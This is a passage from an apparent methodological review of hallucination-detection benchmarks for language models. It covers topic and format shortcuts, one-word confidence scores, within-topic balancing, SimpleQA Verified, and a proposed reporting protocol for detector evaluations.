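| ParaRel | 0.062 → 0.128 | 0.78 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | 0.104 → 0.178 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.104 → 0.112 | 0.73 → 0.70 |
| Explain | 0.153 → 0.067 | 0.81 → 0.65 |

The gap doubles on ParaRel and grows on HotpotQA, but it shrinks by more than half on Explain. The pattern is the same for the 70B model, where the gap rises from 0.039 to 0.154 on ParaRel and falls from 0.160 to 0.089 on Explain. The change on Mintaka is too small to mean much. It looks larger in the paper because the original gap reported there, 0.085, was calculated with HaluEval's AQE.

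HotpotQA's result also depends on the metric. When measured by accuracy, the 8B probe's lead over the baseline shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.3 after the deletion. But the baseline's accuracy after the deletion is suspiciously high for its reported AUROC of 0.554. It is five points better than always answering "wrong", which would normally require an AUROC of at least 0.59.

The implied model-side AUROC falls on all four datasets, including for the 70B model. This calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that the gaps grow because subtracting a stronger baseline hides more of the model-side signal. The refined datasets may only make an existing signal easier to see.

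### Confidence in one word

Seo and colleagues also tested a confidence score that needs almost no training. They tell the model to answer in only one word and average the probabilities of the n likeliest candidates for the first token of the answer:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Training sets n and a threshold, but the threshold doesn't affect AUROC. The correlation with correctness was highest at about n = 15. At that setting, a model can divide its probability among a few plausible words without lowering the score, which falls only if the probability spreads beyond the top 15.

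The one-word instruction helps because a model often begins a normal answer by repeating the question. When LLaMA-3-8B is asked to explain "Breaking Dawn", it gives a high probability to the title, which it could copy from the question even if it had learned nothing about the book. With the one-word instruction, its most likely first token is "Tw", the start of the series name, "Twilight". According to the paper's text, the most likely first token repeated part of the subject's name in 84.5% of the questions in Explain with the normal prompt and 12.1% with the one-word prompt. The paper's table has these columns reversed, but the example fits the text.

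These are the 8B model's AUROCs after refinement:

| Dataset | Confidence, normal prompt | Confidence, one word | Probe | Probe and one-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.595 | 0.731 | 0.703 | 0.761 |
| HotpotQA | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Mintaka | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| Explain | 0.506 | 0.623 | 0.686 | 0.700 |

One-word confidence, a single number, beat a probe that uses thousands of numbers on three of the four datasets. The result was the same with the 70B model, where one-word confidence led by 0.014 to 0.059 on those three and trailed by 0.070 on Explain. It did poorly on Explain, where the answers are long and a single word can't represent everything the model is about to claim.

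The probe had scored higher than one-word confidence on all four original datasets. One-word confidence overtook it mainly because its own score changed by less than 0.04 on every dataset for the 8B model. The method has only n to adjust, so it can't learn which topics a model is bad at.

Confidence still isn't a pure measure of model-side information. With the normal prompt, the confidence score fell from 0.710 to 0.595 on ParaRel's unseen relations, although it depends just as little on the training data. Presumably the model was more confident on the easier of the original relations, and this pattern was weaker for the new ones. Format can matter too, because a yes/no question concentrates the probability on two words and is easier to answer by luck. This may be why one-word confidence lost 0.039 on HotpotQA without the comparison questions.

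### What a drop on new topics can mean

A probe that fails on new topics may have relied on a shortcut, but it can fail just as badly if it learned a real signal that differs between topics. Suppose one direction in a model's hidden states indicates whether the model has stored a history fact, and a different direction does so for science facts. A probe trained on history learns only the history direction, so its AUROC on science may be 0.5 even though the hidden states encode exactly which science facts the model has stored.

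The new topics may also be harder for any detector. ParaRel's scores before and after the change come from different relations, so some of the probe's fall from 0.888 to 0.703 could be due to harder topics.

Transfer between whole datasets is equally hard to interpret. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* trained linear probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, whose questions have answers in a supplied paragraph. The probe for LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.504, while one trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.700, so the activations contained information about errors that the RAGTruth probe missed. The comparison doesn't show whether this information came from the question or the model.

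The 0.504 may have another cause. In several of the study's tables, a probe's AUROC almost exactly equals its recall averaged over right and wrong answers, which happens when someone calculates AUROC from yes/no verdicts instead of the underlying scores. With that calculation, a probe that classifies every answer in a new dataset as wrong gets 0.5, even if its scores rank the answers perfectly. A misplaced threshold may therefore explain part of the failed transfer, and anyone with the original scores could check this.

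The result for Dolly doesn't have this problem. It concerns ReDeEP, a detector that compares how much a model relies on the supplied text with how much it relies on stored knowledge. On Dolly, ReDeEP scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. The Dolly settings seemed to transfer to RAGTruth, where ReDeEP scored 0.723 with them, close to the 0.754 it scored with settings tuned on RAGTruth itself.

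A score of 0.72 on RAGTruth is weak evidence of skill at detecting hallucinations. The dataset combines question answering, summarising and writing descriptions from structured data. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. In the study, a naive classifier that labels every description hallucinated and everything else correct scored 0.712, while ReDeEP scored 0.732 on the same model's outputs. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.395, 0.636 and 0.577.

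To test transfer more fairly, researchers should also train a probe on the new topics and score it within each topic. If that probe does well and the transferred one doesn't, the signal exists but the hidden states encode it differently for the new topics. If both score near 0.5, the new topics probably contain little that this kind of probe can find. In either case, researchers should retrain and test the question-only baseline on the same splits.

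### Balancing right and wrong answers within each topic

Balancing removes a known topic cue completely. For each topic, researchers keep as many right answers as wrong ones and discard the rest. Topic i then supplies the same share rᵢ of the right answers as of the wrong ones. Number the topics in the order in which a topic-only classifier ranks them, starting with the one it trusts least. Its AUROC is

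Σ rᵢ(Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ rⱼ + ½rᵢ) = ½(Σ rᵢ)² = 0.5.

This holds for any ranking of the topics, including one the classifier learned from other data. Balancing within each combination of topic and format removes both cues in the same way.

Balancing right and wrong answers within each topic can discard much of the dataset. If a model answers 100 questions on each of two topics, with accuracies of 80% and 20%, balancing leaves only 20 right and 20 wrong answers per topic, or 80 of the 200. The accuracy doesn't have to be 50%, as long as it is the same for every topic. Keeping all the answers on the easy topic, and 20 right and five wrong ones on the hard topic, makes both accuracies 80% and retains 125 answers, though only 25 of them are about the hard topic.

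Scoring detectors within topics avoids discarding test answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this by task for RAGTruth, using probes that read the hidden states of a separate model. Their AUROC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 averaged over the three tasks, so they gained only a little from the differences between tasks, whereas ReDeEP depended on them heavily. But unlike balancing the training data, changing the score doesn't stop a detector from learning the shortcut.

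Balancing works for only one model at a time, because the labels come from that model's answers. If another model gets 60% of the retained history questions and 90% of the retained science questions right, a topic-only classifier scores 0.70 on that model's answers. Researchers then have to select the questions again, so they test the two models' detectors on different questions.

Balancing can also concentrate labelling errors. Suppose a model answers 20 of 1,000 questions on an obscure topic correctly, and the grader accepts 1% of the 980 wrong answers. The grader then labels about 30 answers "right", although about a third of them are wrong, and balancing keeps all 30.

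And balancing can remove only the cues that someone has tagged, so differences within a topic remain.

### Writing questions with one valid answer

Questions with only one correct answer address the shortcuts that come from faulty answer keys. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI wrote such questions for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Writers had to ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "where" could mean either Chicago or a law firm. Questions about a television character's partner had to name the season.

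A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept only questions on which the two agreed. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of them. Of 56 apparent disagreements, 15 were the grading program's mistakes and 13 were the third person's. The remaining 28 came from real faults, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated the error rate at about 3%.

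Question writers can add a date to questions about changing facts so that the answer key stays correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) accepts questions about facts that never change and questions about a fixed time, such as who was US president in 1995.

A single valid answer makes the labels more accurate, but it doesn't make topics equally difficult.

### Rebalancing SimpleQA

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further problems in SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A random split would put about 95 of those in the training set, enough for a detector to learn how often the model gets them wrong. The researchers removed such near-duplicates and allowed only one question per source page.

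They also removed questions whose sources disagreed and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct for Lilongwe. The ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4. Since only questions with numerical answers changed, its score on those must have risen by more than two points. The old answer key had made numerical questions seem harder than they were, creating a format cue unrelated to the model.

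Dates had made up 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers. Haas and colleagues also evened out the answer types and topics to avoid penalising a model too heavily for one weakness. Equal numbers help with that but, as in HalluTruthQA, they don't remove the topic shortcut.

Choosing difficult questions could strengthen the topic shortcut. When several questions competed for a place, the dataset's creators preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This lowers those models' accuracy on the dataset, and when right answers are rare, the same accuracy gap between topics gives a topic-only classifier a higher AUROC. Newer models may be affected less.

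A small benchmark also gives imprecise results for trained detectors. If a model answers half of the 1,000 questions correctly and 200 are used as the test set, an AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of nearly 0.08. Testing on a fifth of the original SimpleQA would reduce the margin to below 0.04. Not all of the removed questions were faulty, since 809 were removed only because their source websites restrict how AI companies use their content.

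### What a list of benchmark criteria leaves out

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, propose seven properties for a good benchmark:

- hallucinations that occurred naturally
- test labels checked by people
- long source texts
- training labels with realistic errors
- different types of hallucination
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

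They examined 23 existing benchmarks and found none with all seven.

Natural hallucinations remove many of the cues in prewritten answers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector that reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions, where the hallucinations are natural. Using human labels also helps. A language-model judge with a few examples in its prompt scored 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against labels from another language-model judge, presumably because the two judges made similar mistakes. But human labels are expensive for long texts. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so some sentences needed six annotators.

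None of the seven properties concerns a question-only baseline or the error rates of different topics. Answers from several models and subject areas help test how widely a detector works, but they also create more groups with different error rates. On RAGTruth's questions, annotators found hallucinations in 4% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of LLaMA-2-7B's. With equal numbers of answers from each, a classifier that only recognised which model wrote each answer would reach an AUROC of 0.79. A benchmark with all seven properties can therefore still reward shortcuts unless its users report scores for each group.

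### A reporting protocol

The steps below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The first four need no new answers or labels.

1. Publish the number of right and wrong answers for each topic, format and source, and for each model if several wrote the answers. Calculate the AUROC of a classifier that recognises only these groups. This takes a few lines of code and would have exposed the problem with RAGTruth.
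2. Report the detector's AUROC within each group beside the pooled score, with the number of right-wrong pairs behind it. The existing predictions are enough.
3. Train a question-only baseline on the same split as the detector. Then train a classifier on the baseline's features and the detector's together, and report the gain with its uncertainty. If the detector reads the answer, include the answer's length and similar features in the baseline.
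4. Hold out whole topics and retrain both the detector and the baseline. Train another detector on the held-out topics, so that readers can tell a missing signal from one that failed to transfer. A second dataset gives a harder test if its labels already exist.
5. Re-mark a sample of answers from every topic by hand, including some marked right. A few dozen per topic should reveal a badly incomplete answer key, though not a small difference in labelling errors.
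6. For a detector that reads the answer, generate about ten answers to each question and report the within-question AUROC. This multiplies the cost of generating and grading by ten. It can't test a predictor that acts before the answer.
7. For a claim that a detector reads information private to the model, run the swap test on questions where two models disagree. This requires a second model's answers and hidden states, and enough questions to leave a useful number of disagreements.
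8. Write new questions if the earlier steps show that the existing ones are beyond repair. Have a second person answer each one independently, then repeat the first three steps for every model, because even flawless questions can have error rates that differ by topic.
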